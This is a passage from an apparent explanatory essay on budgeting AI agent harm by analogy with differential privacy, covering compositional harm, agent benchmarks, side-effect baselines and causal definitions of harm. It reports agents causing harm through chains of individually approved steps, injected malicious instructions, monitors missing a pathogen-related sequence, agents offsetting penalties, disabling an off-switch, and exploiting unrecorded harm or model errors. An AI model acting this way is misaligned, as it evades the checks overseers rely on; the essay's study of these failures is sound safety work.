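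In Spera's model, removing a capability can never make a safe set unsafe. A gatekeeper could therefore keep a list of the smallest dangerous combinations and block anything that completes one. This is less reliable for actions, because some actions are protective. Deleting a database may be disastrous unless it has been backed up, so blocking the backup makes things worse. The list can also get long. For 100 reads and 100 emails, it has 10,000 pairs unless someone writes a single rule about reads and emails that covers them all.

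To find out how common joint preconditions are, Spera examined 900 records of tasks that use several tools, drawn from two public benchmarks. In 42.6% of them, at least one step needed two or more earlier results at once. The figure was 47.4% for ToolBench, where an automated rule identified the dependencies, and 36.5% for TaskBench, which comes with its own dependency labels. Two people labelled a tenth of the ToolBench records by hand and mostly agreed with each other, but Spera has yet to repeat the study on other benchmarks. Nearly all useful work, including the flight booking, has joint preconditions. The 42.6% therefore measures how often steps depend on each other in the way that could make harm superadditive, not how often harm occurs, and Spera doesn't claim otherwise.

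### Fair parts and unfair wholes

Dwork, who helped define differential privacy, has found the same difficulty in fairness. *Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) starts from a definition of fairness for a single classifier, a procedure that gives each person a yes or a no, possibly at random. The classifier is fair if people who are similar for the task have similar chances of a yes. For example, two people equally suited to a job should have equal chances of seeing an advert for it.

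Suppose Ann and Ben are equally suited to a job, and the employer bids with probability 0.5 to show each of them its advert. A grocery delivery service bids for the same space, with probability 0.8 for Ann and 0.2 for Ben, because Ann is far more likely to order groceries. Each advertiser is fair by the standard of its own task. But the page has room for only one advert, and the grocery service pays more, so it wins whenever both bid. Ann sees the job advert with probability 0.2 × 0.5, or 10%, and Ben with probability 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%.

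The gap of 30 percentage points equals the employer's bidding probability, 0.5, times the difference between the grocery service's two probabilities, 0.6. It disappears only if one of those numbers is zero. Dwork and Ilvento prove more generally that, for all but trivial tasks and whatever rule the website uses to break ties, some classifiers that are fair on their own become unfair when they compete. They also cite studies of real advertising, including one in which adverts meant to be gender-neutral reached people unevenly because some groups' attention was in higher demand.

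They propose a simple repair in which the website picks one advertiser at random before either has looked at the person, and then runs only that advertiser's classifier. If each advertiser is equally likely to be picked, Ann and Ben each see the job advert with probability 25%. The drawback is that the space sometimes stays empty when the other advertiser would have used it. As with the fresh noise in differential privacy, the guarantee comes from designing how the parts interact, and testing the parts separately could not provide it. Separate testing can also make a system look worse than it is, because unfair parts can sometimes form a fair whole.

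College admissions, another of their examples, are easier to budget for. Suppose one applicant has a 20% chance at each of two colleges, another has a 10% chance at each, and we want to allow a gap of at most ten points. Each college meets that standard, but if they decide independently, the applicants' chances of getting into at least one are 36% and 19%, a gap of 17 points. When decisions are independent, the overall gap is never more than the sum of the separate gaps, which is 20 points here. So if each college kept its own gap to five points, the overall gap would stay within ten. This kind of budget doesn't help Ann, because the employer's own gap is already zero.

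### How often it happens in tests of agents

The proofs show that harmless steps can combine into harm, but not how often agents take such steps. Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed figures in *SABER*. They ran 13 language models as coding agents on 716 tasks, for a total of 9,308 runs. Each task takes place in an isolated software project where the agent's commands actually change files, databases and permissions. In 289 tasks, an attacker has hidden malicious instructions in the project. In 186, there is no attacker, but a risky shortcut is available. In the other 241, something in the project, such as a comment in the code, indicates that doing what the user asks would be unsafe.

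Fixed rules first check each run for known dangerous commands and for changes such as mass deletion. A language model then reads the record for harm the rules missed. Hu and colleagues count the harm as compositional if the model finds that steps that each looked harmless combined to cause it, or if an automatic check finds a sequence that signals such harm, like reading sensitive data and then sending it out. They exclude runs in which the agent made no progress or refused even though there was a safe way to do the task, and call the rest effective runs.

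Compositional harm occurred in 5.7% of effective runs for Claude Opus 4.6, 11.0% for GPT-5.4 and 37.6% for DeepSeek-R1, the highest rate of the 13 models. The average was 21.0%. Newer models have since replaced the two best performers, so current rates may differ. The rate was still 15.0% in tasks with a risky shortcut and no malicious instructions, so the harm didn't require an attacker.

The rate varies a good deal with the type of harm:

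| Type of task | Runs with any harm | Runs with compositional harm |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access | 82.2% | 32.9% |
| Sending data or connecting to outside systems | 79.2% | 30.8% |
| Leaking information | 80.0% | 28.1% |
| Gaining extra privileges | 67.9% | 21.8% |
| Changes that persist into later sessions | 75.8% | 19.7% |
| Tampering with code | 63.3% | 17.1% |
| Destroying data | 77.9% | 14.0% |
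| Destroying files | 69.4% | 8.1% |

This is roughly what we would expect from the read-and-email example. A leak requires both access to the data and a way to send it out, whereas a single command can destroy files. In one task, the user wants to free disk space by clearing out one project's old files, and the agent can use either a tool that moves only those files or a faster one that also deletes the other projects' files. Per-action charges could handle that choice. They could also handle much of the other harm, since in every row most harmful runs were not compositional.

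The main weakness of these figures is the judge. People reviewed 360 of the runs that needed the language model and agreed with 97.2% of its labels, but those labels described the overall outcome, such as "harmful completion". Hu and colleagues report no separate check of whether the harm was compositional. They also ran the agents without a gatekeeper, so we don't know how many of these sequences a checker of single actions would have approved.

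In *SciTrace*, Swaminathan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested AI research agents on risky scientific tasks while an existing safety monitor checked each tool call. Another model, GPT-4o, then judged each whole sequence. For an agent based on the model Qwen2.5-72B, GPT-4o judged 80 sequences unsafe even though the monitor had approved every call in them. In one, the agent looked up a pathogen's genome, searched for genes that confer antibiotic resistance, and requested a prediction of a protein's structure.

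A second checker, which sees the history of calls before deciding on the next one, caught 63 of the 80, or 78.8%. In the pathogen case it blocked the third call and steered the agent towards a harmless organism. It did worst in information science, where it caught 9 of 14, perhaps because its designers had mainly dangerous chemistry and biology in mind. So looking at the history helps a lot, but the checker still let 17 sequences through.

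The 80 cases show that such sequences occur, but not how often, because it isn't clear how many sequences they came from. A monitor's approval also doesn't prove that a call was harmless by itself, since the monitor may have missed the harm. In an informal check on 60 tasks, GPT-4o's scores matched human ones fairly well in biology and chemistry (a correlation of about 0.81) but less well in physics and materials science (about 0.62). A direct test of superadditivity would measure the harm of each step alone and compare the sum with the harm of the whole sequence, and neither benchmark does this.

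### Influence and resources

The evidence on influence and resources is thinner. Resources can have increasing returns, meaning that the more an agent has, the more easily it can get more. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes other writers' argument that this would happen with a hypothetical superintelligent AI. Extra computing power would make the AI more capable, which would help it acquire more computing power and make it harder for anyone to intervene. Nobody has measured such a process in a real system.

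Suppose an agent starts with 100 units of computing power and each action increases its holdings by 1%. The first action gains one unit, so a gatekeeper that counts one unit per action will record a gain of 1,000 units after 1,000 actions. The agent will actually have about 2.1 million units, or 21,000 times what it started with. The gatekeeper can fix this by using logarithms, which also make privacy losses add: growth factors multiply, so their logarithms add. It can count each action as the natural logarithm of 1.01, about 0.00995, and set the cap at the logarithm of 2, about 0.693. It will then stop the agent after 69 actions, just before its holdings double. This works as long as no action can increase the agent's holdings by more than 1%. If the agent's growth rate rises as it grows, an amount per action fixed at the start will be too low.

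Influence often has a threshold. Someone who holds more than half of a company's voting shares can usually outvote everybody else. If an agent is buying shares, the gatekeeper can count them, as it counted the orders of paper, and stop the agent at half. But the threshold can move without the agent doing anything. An agent with 45 of a company's 100 shares has a minority. If the company then buys back and cancels 20 shares from other holders, the agent has 45 out of 80, or 56%. The gatekeeper approved nothing in between. (Several agents could also cross the line together while each stays below it.)

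### Slow accumulation and collapse

Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis is that many small harms from AI could gradually make society less resilient, until some event triggers the collapse of civilisation. Most writing about existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of a decline from which humanity never recovers) concentrates instead on what she calls decisive risk, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent AI.

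Her main support is a scenario set in 2040. By then, AI-made propaganda has poisoned public debate, household devices are easy to hack, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Society copes with each of these problems. Then a cyberattack cuts the power on three continents, and already unstable markets crash. People who no longer trust the news or their governments can't organise a response, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

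Kasirzadeh compares this with climate change, where many minor emissions have a large combined effect. But emissions are easier to budget for than the harms in her scenario. A tonne of carbon dioxide has much the same effect whoever emits it, so a government can set a carbon budget by adding up tonnes. The harms in her scenario are of different kinds and make each other worse, so they are more like the read and the email.

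Kasirzadeh considers two objections. The first is that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. She replies that today's world is far more interconnected, citing how quickly COVID-19 spread from one region and disrupted economies everywhere. This supports the claim that a collapse could be global, but not that it would be permanent. The second objection is that nobody can track so many interacting effects. She answers that the complexity is real and is a reason to build better monitoring. This seems a fair reply about research priorities, but a gatekeeper needs a number today, and she leaves open where the critical thresholds lie and how to model the feedback between harms.

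Other writers have taken up her distinction, again by argument. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) traces the idea to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote in 2002 that a slow decline could still depend on choices made early on. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) applies it to the economy, where it expects polarisation to grow because of less widely shared prosperity, poorer learning and unequal access to AI. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) draws the line differently. It classes any rapid collapse past a tipping point as decisive, even if the weakness behind it built up over time, and reserves "accumulative" for a gradual loss of human power. This difference matters for a budget because, if the loss were gradual and even, with each step taking away about as much as the last, adding up the charges could give the correct total, provided somebody could measure the steps.

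Vredenburgh, of the London School of Economics, gives a real case of hidden accumulation. For decades before the financial crisis, deregulation let banks hold less and less cash in reserve. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so for a long time nothing went badly wrong that might have prompted stricter rules. Eventually reserves fell so low that the system could no longer absorb a shock. A ledger that records harm only after it happens, like the one in *G-CARB*, would have been nearly empty until the crash. Central banks now run stress tests, which estimate how banks would cope with a sudden shock. Unlike a budget, these tests measure how fragile the system is now, without adding up the actions that made it so.

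Vredenburgh also explains why sensible people might approve every step. Under the precautionary principle, roughly, we should not choose a policy with a high enough chance of very serious harm. The principle will probably permit a single decision to release a slightly more advanced AI system, because the added risk is tiny and the benefits are large. But it would probably call for caution if we applied it to all such decisions together. The principle does not determine whether we should assess the decisions one at a time or together. She takes this point from the philosopher Johanna Thoma, who calls these cases of cumulative risk.

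Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, replying to Vredenburgh, accept this as a description of politics but think an ideal version of the principle would escape the problem. Each year of AI development embeds AI more deeply in society and makes later development harder to stop. An ideal decision-maker would count that effect as part of that year's risk, and at some point the risk would be high enough to require a ban, although they admit it might be hard to tell when. They also note that the two kinds of risk can occur together, since AIs might accumulate power slowly and then use it to destroy humanity all at once.

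A harm budget would settle the question of scope, because its cap applies to all approved actions together. But if Cappelen and colleagues are right about what the total should include, the amount counted against the budget for each action must reflect both the harm it does now and how much more dangerous it makes later actions, including some that nobody has proposed yet.

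## Can harm be assigned to a single action in advance?

Differential privacy compares the same two datasets throughout. A gatekeeper that counts an action's harm against an agent also needs a baseline, and the amount it counts can depend heavily on which baseline it uses. Suppose an agent cancels the firm's last order with a supplier that is about to go bankrupt anyway. The harm looks large compared with the supplier's position yesterday, but there may be none compared with what would have happened by next week without the cancellation.

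### Four baselines

Most work on baselines comes from research on side effects, the incidental damage an AI agent does while pursuing a goal. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) tested several baselines on gridworlds, simple simulations where an agent moves from square to square. At each step, the agent received its task reward minus a penalty for how far the world had departed from the baseline.

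One option is to use the state of the world when the agent started as the baseline, but this counts changes that would have happened without the agent. In one gridworld, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer, who eats it. With two of the three kinds of penalty, an agent using this baseline learned to take the dish off the belt, because the change can't be undone once the customer has eaten. A gatekeeper with the same baseline would count against an office agent every customer the firm lost while the agent was running, whatever the reason.

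Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, compare the world with one in which nobody ever turned the AI on. To make this precise, they imagine that the signal to start the AI has a tiny chance of failing. They ask whether a huge number of varied facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange, have nearly the same probabilities whether or not the signal gets through. The customer eats the sushi in both cases, so under this baseline, that doesn't count against the AI.

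Krakovna and colleagues found a different fault when they tested a similar baseline, in which the agent is on but never does anything. In their gridworld, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it reaches the end and breaks. If the agent had done nothing, the vase would have broken, so the intact vase counts as a departure from the baseline and the agent is penalised for as long as it stays intact. Under several of the penalties they tested, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt, which they call offsetting. A gatekeeper that penalised only harm would not penalise the rescue, but it would let the agent smash the vase afterwards without penalty, because the vase was going to break anyway.

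Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, therefore compare each action with doing nothing at that step only. After the rescue, the comparison starts from a world with an intact vase, so breaking it counts. Their penalty, called attainable utility preservation, measures how much an action a in a state s changes the agent's ability to pursue a list of other goals:

penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|, summed over the goals i.

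Qᵢ is the most reward the agent could expect for goal i from then on. The goals can be random, and as few as five were enough in the experiments. The penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses, so it measures influence more than harm.

Comparing an action with doing nothing for one step can miss most of a delayed effect. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, the agent will be shut down unless it disables its off-switch within the first two steps. Suppose staying on earns 1 per step, with each step worth 0.4% less than the one before. Staying on forever is then worth 250. If the agent does nothing now, it can still disable the switch at the next step, which is worth 249. The penalty for disabling the switch immediately is therefore only 1, even though the agent has avoided a shutdown that would have lost it 250. The usual fix is to compare the two choices by what would happen over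 many later steps if the agent did nothing further.

Doing nothing can be a poor baseline for judging an action. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. An agent that spills coffee in the car is not penalized, because the spill is compared with a crash. The researchers suggest that following the road would be a better baseline, but that such a policy is hard to define for tasks in general.

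*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) allows any default action or policy as the baseline, such as standard clinical guidelines. It proves that the default action always has zero expected harm, whatever the environment. This makes normal practice a poor baseline when that practice is bad. If a firm's staff routinely send payroll files to the wrong people, an agent that does the same has zero expected harm by this measure. Using a trusted policy as the baseline, meaning one chosen for its acceptably low risk, would at least exclude that case.

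### Dividing a harm of 100 between two actions

Choosing a baseline doesn't settle how to divide one harm among several actions. Suppose the baseline is that the agent does nothing, and a leak does 100 units of harm. In one case, the leak happens only if the agent reads a file and then emails it. In the other, the agent emails the same figure to the same supplier twice, and either email alone would have caused the leak.

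A common test measures how much of the harm would not have happened without the action. When the leak needs both actions, removing either one prevents all of the harm, so the gatekeeper assigns 100 to each and 200 in total. When either action is enough, removing one changes nothing, so the gatekeeper assigns zero to both. Assigning each action the harm it would cause alone makes the opposite mistakes, giving a total of zero when both actions are needed and 200 when either is enough.

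| Charging rule | Leak needs both actions | Either action is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone harm | 0 + 0 = 0 | 100 + 100 = 200 |
| Harm but for the action | 100 + 100 = 200 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Shapley value | 50 + 50 = 100 | 50 + 50 = 100 |
| Harm added in order | 0 + 100 = 100 | 100 + 0 = 100 |

A cautious gatekeeper could assign the higher of the first two figures, which would cover both versions but not every case. Suppose the agent sends three emails, and any two of them let the supplier work out everyone's salary. Each email is harmless alone, and the leak still happens if we leave out any one of them, so both rules assign zero harm to each email.

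The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, assigns each action the harm it adds, averaged over every possible order of the actions. This assumes that harm depends only on which actions the agent takes, not on their order. If the leak needs both the read and the email, whichever comes second adds 100 and the first adds nothing, so each has a share of 50. The shares always sum to the total harm because the added harms sum to it in every order.

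However, the gatekeeper can't work out the shares until it has the complete list of actions. Suppose the agent reads the file once and sends n emails, any of which could leak it. In a random order, the read adds the full 100 unless it comes before all the emails, which has a probability of 1 in n + 1. Its share is therefore 100 × n/(n + 1), which is 0 if no emails follow, 50 if one does and 90 if nine do. The gatekeeper has to assign the read a share before the number of emails is known.

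The rule in the last row of the table avoids the wait by charging for harm in the order in which the actions really come. Let Wₜ be the harm that will happen if the agent stops after t actions. The charge for action t is Wₜ − Wₜ₋₁, and the charges for k actions add up to

(W₁ − W₀) + (W₂ − W₁) + … + (Wₖ − Wₖ₋₁) = Wₖ − W₀.

This is exactly the harm the agent has done compared with never acting. The rule amounts to skipping one step at a time with full knowledge of the consequences. It resembles the identity for privacy loss, in which each term depends on everything before it. So a gatekeeper with perfect foresight could divide the harm of a sequence among its actions as they happen.

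A harm budget would still lack some of what makes a privacy budget convenient. The same email counts as 0 harm before the agent has read the file and 100 afterwards, so nobody can assign a fixed harm to emails in advance, as a data holder can set an ε for a mechanism. The harm assigned to an action can also be negative. An agent that rescues the vase earns a credit that can offset the harm of breaking it again, so the problem of offsetting returns.

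If the gatekeeper counts increases in W but gives no credit for decreases, the total is never less than the true harm, but it can be much more. Suppose an agent takes the firm's website offline for maintenance and then restores it. If leaving the site offline would cost £10,000, the gatekeeper charges £10,000 for the first step and gives nothing back for the second. Thirty rounds would use £300,000 of the budget while doing hardly any real harm.

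### Causal definitions of harm

Researchers on causation have met the same difficulty when defining harm. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) discusses a philosopher's example in which Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a flaming cannonball hits his body. He would have died even without the heart attack, so it did him no harm if harm means being worse off than he would otherwise have been.

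Suppose Batman dies of a heart attack just before a cannonball would have killed him. He would have died without the heart attack too, so comparing the two outcomes doesn't show that it caused his death. "A Causal Analysis of Harm" replaces this test with a definition of causation that lets us keep some actual facts fixed while we imagine a cause away. The cannonball did not in fact kill Batman. If we keep that fact and remove the heart attack, he lives, so the heart attack caused his death. An action then harms someone if it causes an outcome worse than both what an alternative would have caused and a default level of well-being. The default explains why Batman doesn't harm Robin by failing to give him golf clubs, unless Robin had good reason to expect them.

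*Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) defines how much harm an action causes. The amount is the value of the default or of the alternative outcome, whichever is lower, minus the value of what actually happened. If there are several alternatives, the largest difference counts. This helps with the two emails, because the first informed the supplier and the second did not, so the charges are 100 and 0. But when the leak needs both a read and an email, each is a cause of the whole leak, and the charges still come to 200. The definition can be used to determine whether a given action harmed someone and by how much, but not to divide a total among several actions.

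Richens and colleagues define harm differently, as the amount by which a person would have been better off under the default action. They average this over the possible outcomes, counting an outcome as zero if the person would have been no better off. The two definitions give different answers even for a simple medical choice. Half of the patients with a certain disease die without treatment. Treatment 1 cures 60% and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom die. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%, so 80% of patients survive with either treatment.

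Richens and colleagues measure harm against a default of no treatment. They find that treatment 1 harms nobody, because it never kills a patient who would otherwise have lived. Treatment 2 harms 10% of patients, because it kills 20% and half of those would have recovered without it. Beckers and colleagues compare each treatment with all the alternatives, and find that treatment 1 harms 16% of patients and treatment 2 harms 20%. The figure for treatment 1 is 16% because 20% of patients die after it, and treatment 2 would have cured four in five of them. By this definition, the harm attributed to an agent's action could increase because somebody had given the agent a better tool that it didn't use.

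Each group objects to the other's definition. Beckers and colleagues point out that if the default is not treating the patient, a hospital that treats nobody harms nobody. If the default is to follow clinical guidelines, a doctor who follows them and sets off a rare, severe allergic reaction has done no harm, which also seems wrong. Richens and colleagues reply that the default in the allergy case should be not treating the patient, and that any question about harm includes a choice of default.

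They also offer a counterexample to the definition of harm in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*. A soldier is drowning in a river while an officer stands on the bank. One enemy sharpshooter will shoot the soldier if the officer attempts a rescue, and another will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays put and the soldier dies, as he would have in any case. By the definition, the officer harmed the soldier, because the first sharpshooter did not fire, and if we hold that fact fixed, a rescue would have succeeded.

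The expanded version of *Quantifying Harm* describes how the dispute has since spread to precision medicine. Dawid and Senn defend the usual practice of treating patients whenever this raises the average survival rate, which makes treatments 1 and 2 equally good. Mueller and Pearl would give extra weight to patients who die from a treatment but would have lived without it, which favours treatment 1. Letting users pick the default for each question may be reasonable in a clinic, but a harm budget needs one default from the start. Otherwise, the harms it counts will be measured from different points.

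A gatekeeper may also be unable to measure counterfactual harm, even with plenty of data. Richens and colleagues show that this harm depends on what would have happened to the same person under a different action, which nobody can observe. Death rates alone give only an upper limit, because the share of patients harmed can't exceed the share who would survive untreated (50%) or the share who die after treatment (20%). A gatekeeper with only these figures would have to count the harm as 20% for both treatments, although Richens and colleagues put the true harm at 0% and 10%.

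### Adding up harms defined this way

Richens and colleagues sum harms over time in a brief sketch of an agent that chooses treatments for depression. At each step, training subtracts a multiple of the harm from the agent's reward, with harm measured relative to the standard treatment for the patient's current condition. But the comparison covers only the reward for that step. If a drug does its damage two weeks later, the harm term may not count it, because by then the standard treatment would also be given to an already damaged patient.

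Beckers and colleagues argue that simply adding up harm across people can mislead. If one policy does a unit of harm to each of 1,000 people chosen at random, and another does the same to 1,000 people from one poor minority, the totals are equal, but most of us would object more to the second. They propose adding a penalty when an identifiable group suffers much more than the average.

They also suggest adjusting probabilities to match how people see risk. For example, they put the chance of a fatal accident when driving at the speed limit at one in a million, and note that drivers tend to treat it as zero. This may describe how people feel about a single trip, but a budget that did the same would count a million trips as zero risk, although the chance of at least one fatal accident among them is about 63%.

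### The same action in different worlds

Even with an agreed baseline and definition, an action's harm depends on facts the action doesn't determine. Emailing a payroll figure to a supplier does no harm if the supplier's spam filter deletes the email. It might do £1,000 of harm if a clerk reads it, and £50,000 if the clerk passes it to a competitor who is trying to hire the firm's staff. Similarly, whether twelve orders of paper are wasteful or a bargain depends on whether the price falls or doubles next week.

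An action's harm can grow through what people later do with its output, whereas privacy loss is immune to such post-processing. After the gatekeeper has recorded £1,000 of harm for the email, the clerk can raise the harm to £50,000 by forwarding it, even if the agent does nothing more.

The harm from a release can vary even when ε is fixed. In *Exploring the Limits of Differential Privacy*, Clark, Garfinkel and claffy imagine that 100 firms report what share of their computers have the latest security patch, and that a trusted body publishes the average with noise added. With ε = 1, the published figure is within 0.03 of the true average 95% of the time. If the true average is 0.5, readers learn little about any one firm. If it is 0, they can tell that almost no computers have the patch, and every firm looks bad. If it is 1, the firms would welcome the result. The privacy guarantee is the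 same in all three cases, but actual harm, they write, depends on "the result and the context of the query, not the underlying math".

The trusted body can't solve this by adding more noise when the average is embarrassing, because the extra noise would reveal the secret. Clark and colleagues suggest asking a different question, such as how many firms have patched more than half of their computers. Even if the answer is none, any firm can claim to have patched 49%. A gatekeeper could similarly restrict an agent to actions that do little harm in any likely circumstances, such as drafting emails for a person to send, provided the agent can still do its job.

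### Why the worst case is no help

A gatekeeper that copied differential privacy more directly would score each action by the most harm it could do in any possible world, but every useful action would then get the same score. For example, an AI might send either "yes" or "no". In one possible world, somebody will set off a bomb on reading "yes" but not "no", and in another, the reverse is true. The worst-case harm of each message, compared with the other, is therefore a bomb going off. The same argument applies to staying silent. An action can score below the maximum only if its results don't reliably differ from the baseline's, which would make it useless.

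We can put this more exactly. Let D be the harm of the worst disaster, P(y) the probability of a result y if the agent takes the action, and Q(y) its probability under the baseline. In the worst possible world, the disaster follows exactly those results that the action makes more likely. The extra expected harm is then

D × Σ [P(y) − Q(y)], summed over the results y for which P(y) is greater than Q(y).

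If the action and the baseline never lead to the same result, the sum is 1 and the charge is D. If the agent says "yes" with probability 51% and the baseline says it with probability 50%, the charge is D/100. The agent can keep its charges low only by acting almost exactly as the baseline would.

Differential privacy can tolerate worst-case assumptions because its designers add noise until one person's record hardly affects the output. In a version of *Exploring the Limits of Differential Privacy* that he wrote alone, Clark (2023) considers an intruder who already knows the patch rates of 99 out of 100 firms. Modest noise still stops the intruder from working out the last firm's rate, although a low or high result may give a hint. With only ten firms, keeping the noise that small would require ε = 10, and the intruder could make a very good guess. A data holder can respond by adding noise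 or collecting more records, but a gatekeeper can't reduce the effects of an AI agent's actions in the same way, because those effects are the reason for having the agent.

Armstrong and Levinstein suggest a more sensible limit, which is to count only the change that someone could have predicted beforehand. In their example, an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter, who votes for Alice instead of Bob partly because there were apricots instead of biscuits. Alice wins the election by that one vote. They argue that the breakfast shouldn't count as high impact, because any number of small things could have swung such a close election. This limit seems right, but it makes the harm assigned to an action depend on the quality of the predictions.

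### Bounding harm within a world model

The gatekeeper can now use a world model in place of "any possible world" and count the harm that the model predicts. The simulation lemma, a standard result in reinforcement learning, shows how errors in the model add up over many steps.

Suppose that at every step, regardless of what has happened so far and what the agent does, the model's probability for any event at that step is within η of the true probability. If the model and the real world run side by side, their random events can be matched so that the two agree at each step with probability at least 1 − η. The chance that they have diverged by step t is then at most tη. Until they diverge, the same things happen in both, so the model's estimate of the chance of a disaster within t steps is wrong by at most tη.

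With η = 0.001, if a model predicts no disaster in 100 steps, the true chance could still be as high as 10%. Over 1,000 steps, the bound reaches 100% and is useless. (A slightly more careful calculation gives 63%, in line with Dalrymple and colleagues' example.) To keep the error below 1 in 1,000 over 1,000 steps, η would have to be below one in a million.

The error grows faster if harm can happen at every step. Suppose each step can do up to £100 of harm. The prediction for step t can be wrong by up to £100 × tη, and the prediction for the total over T steps by up to £100 × η × T(T + 1)/2. With η = 0.001, the total can be off by up to £505 over 100 steps and £50,050 over 1,000, so ten times as many steps allow about a hundred times the error.

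These figures are worst cases, and real errors will often be smaller or cancel out. But an agent that searches for actions the gatekeeper will approve can make the errors worse. Some actions look harmless only because the model is wrong about them, and such a search will tend to find them.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), a follow-up to attainable utility preservation, relies less on the model's accuracy. It allows any score for how risky an action looks in place of the original penalty, and adjusts the weight on that score as the agent works. This gives a guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. Such a guarantee suits frequent, survivable harms, such as unnecessary orders of paper, but is of little use for a disaster that can happen only once.

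### A cautious committee of theories

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, try to bound the chance of harm without knowing which model of the world is true. They consider several theories that fit the evidence equally well, one of which is correct, and take the highest chance of harm that any of them predicts. That figure can't be lower than the correct theory's.

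Some theories are more plausible than others, so the system gives each one a prior probability and updates it to a posterior probability as data arrive. To assess a proposed action, the system multiplies each theory's posterior by the chance of harm that the theory predicts. It then selects the theory with the highest product and uses that theory's predicted chance of harm as its estimate.

Suppose one theory has a posterior of 90% and predicts a 1% chance of harm, while another has a posterior of 0.5% and predicts certain harm. Multiplying each posterior by the predicted chance of harm gives 0.009 and 0.005. The first theory has the larger product, so its prediction of 1% becomes the estimate. If the second theory's posterior were 1%, its product would be 0.01, and the estimate would jump to 100%. Bengio and colleagues prove that with enough data, this estimate is never below the true chance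 of harm. The proof requires the true theory to have some prior probability and the observations to be independent draws from one distribution. It doesn't establish how much data is enough.

An agent's observations aren't independent, since each action affects what it sees next. For this case, Bengio and colleagues derive bounds that hold with a chosen probability. They again use a likelihood ratio, which divides the average probability that all the theories assign to the observations, weighted by their priors, by the probability that the true theory assigns. The true theory's posterior falls below its prior only when this ratio exceeds 1. If the true theory generates the data, the chance that the ratio ever exceeds 1/δ is at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior.

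If the true theory has a prior of 1% and we choose δ = 5%, its posterior will probably never fall below 0.05%. A gatekeeper can therefore consider every theory with a posterior of at least 0.05% and use the highest chance of harm among them. With a probability of at least 95%, this estimate will be no lower than the true chance of harm for any action in the run. The 5% chance of an estimate being too low doesn't grow with the number of steps, unlike the error in the simulation lemma.

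The guarantee requires a great deal of caution. As many as 2,000 theories could have a posterior of 0.05%, and any one of them can block an action by predicting disaster. In the earlier example, the theory with a posterior of 0.5% would now raise the estimate to 100%. A smaller δ makes the guarantee more reliable but lets in even more theories. The guarantee also requires knowing roughly how much prior probability the true theory received, and it doesn't hold if that theory isn't on the list.

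Bengio and colleagues leave open how to produce good data about harm, and warn that an agent might tamper with the evidence. If the system learns about harm from a record, the agent could seek out unusual situations in which harm occurs but isn't recorded. They propose using their bounds to reject individual actions that are too risky. They don't add the bounds up over a run, so an agent could still take a long series of actions that are each just below the limit.

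## Can expected harm or the chance of disaster be budgeted instead?

A gatekeeper can keep a sound budget for harm, however actions combine to cause it, if it deducts the harm each action adds on average, given everything that has happened so far. A read followed by an email can do more harm than either alone, but the total is still the sum of the harm added at each step. Averages also add up whether or not the events are related, so the gatekeeper doesn't need perfect foresight.

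### Why expected harm adds

Let Xₜ be the harm that action t adds, and let mₜ be the average of Xₜ given what the gatekeeper knows when it decides. Suppose the charge cₜ for every approved action is at least mₜ, blocked actions do no harm, and the charges never total more than a cap B. Averaging Xₜ over everything that could happen gives the same answer as averaging it within each history first and then across histories. Writing E for the average, we get

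E[X₁ + … + Xₖ] = E[m₁ + … + mₖ] ≤ E[c₁ + … + cₖ] ≤ B.

Zhang and colleagues prove this for the optional ledger in CASEL, where Xₜ is the damage a tool call does if it is wrong and zero if it is right. The proof does not assume that errors are independent.

Suppose the office agent sends five emails, each with a different private file attached. Each email has a 2% chance of reaching the wrong person, which would cost £1,000. The budget charges each email its expected loss of £20, so a cap of £100 allows all five. If the mistakes are independent, there is about a 10% chance of at least one leak, usually costing £1,000. If a single wrong setting would misdirect all five, there is a 2% chance of losing £5,000. The average loss is £100 in both cases.

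The cap also limits the chance of a large loss. If harm is never negative and averages at most £100, the chance that it reaches £5,000 is at most 2%, since a higher chance would push the average above £100. The wrong setting reaches this limit exactly.

### When the charges are estimates

The theorem holds only if every charge is at least as high as the action's true expected harm. Zhang and colleagues tested this by simulating 20 sets of 6,000 runs, with 20 actions in each run, and charging each action their best estimate of its expected harm. The charge was too low for 54% of the actions that the agent carried out directly. An estimate that is right on average will often be too low in a particular case. The errors partly cancelled, and actual harm from these actions exceeded the cap by 2% at one setting and by 10% when the cap was half as large.

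The ledger also left out the harm from errors that got through after it, or another part of CASEL, sent an action for checking. This harm made up about half of the total.

More surprisingly, the budget made things worse. With the same amount of computing used for checks, serious harm occurred in 11.82% of runs with the ledger and 7.02% without it. Once the ledger was full, it triggered checks on low-risk actions late in a run, which used up computing that would have been more useful elsewhere. The simulation relied on assumptions about how well each kind of check works, so these rates may not carry over to real agents. But the same problem could plausibly affect any budget that fills up in the order actions arrive.

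### Budgeting the chance of disaster

Averages suit a firm that can absorb a bad month and carry on. For a disaster that can happen only once, the gatekeeper can budget its probability instead. The hazard hₜ is the chance that the disaster happens at step t, given the history and no disaster so far. If the hazards are the same in every history, the chance of getting through k steps is a product,

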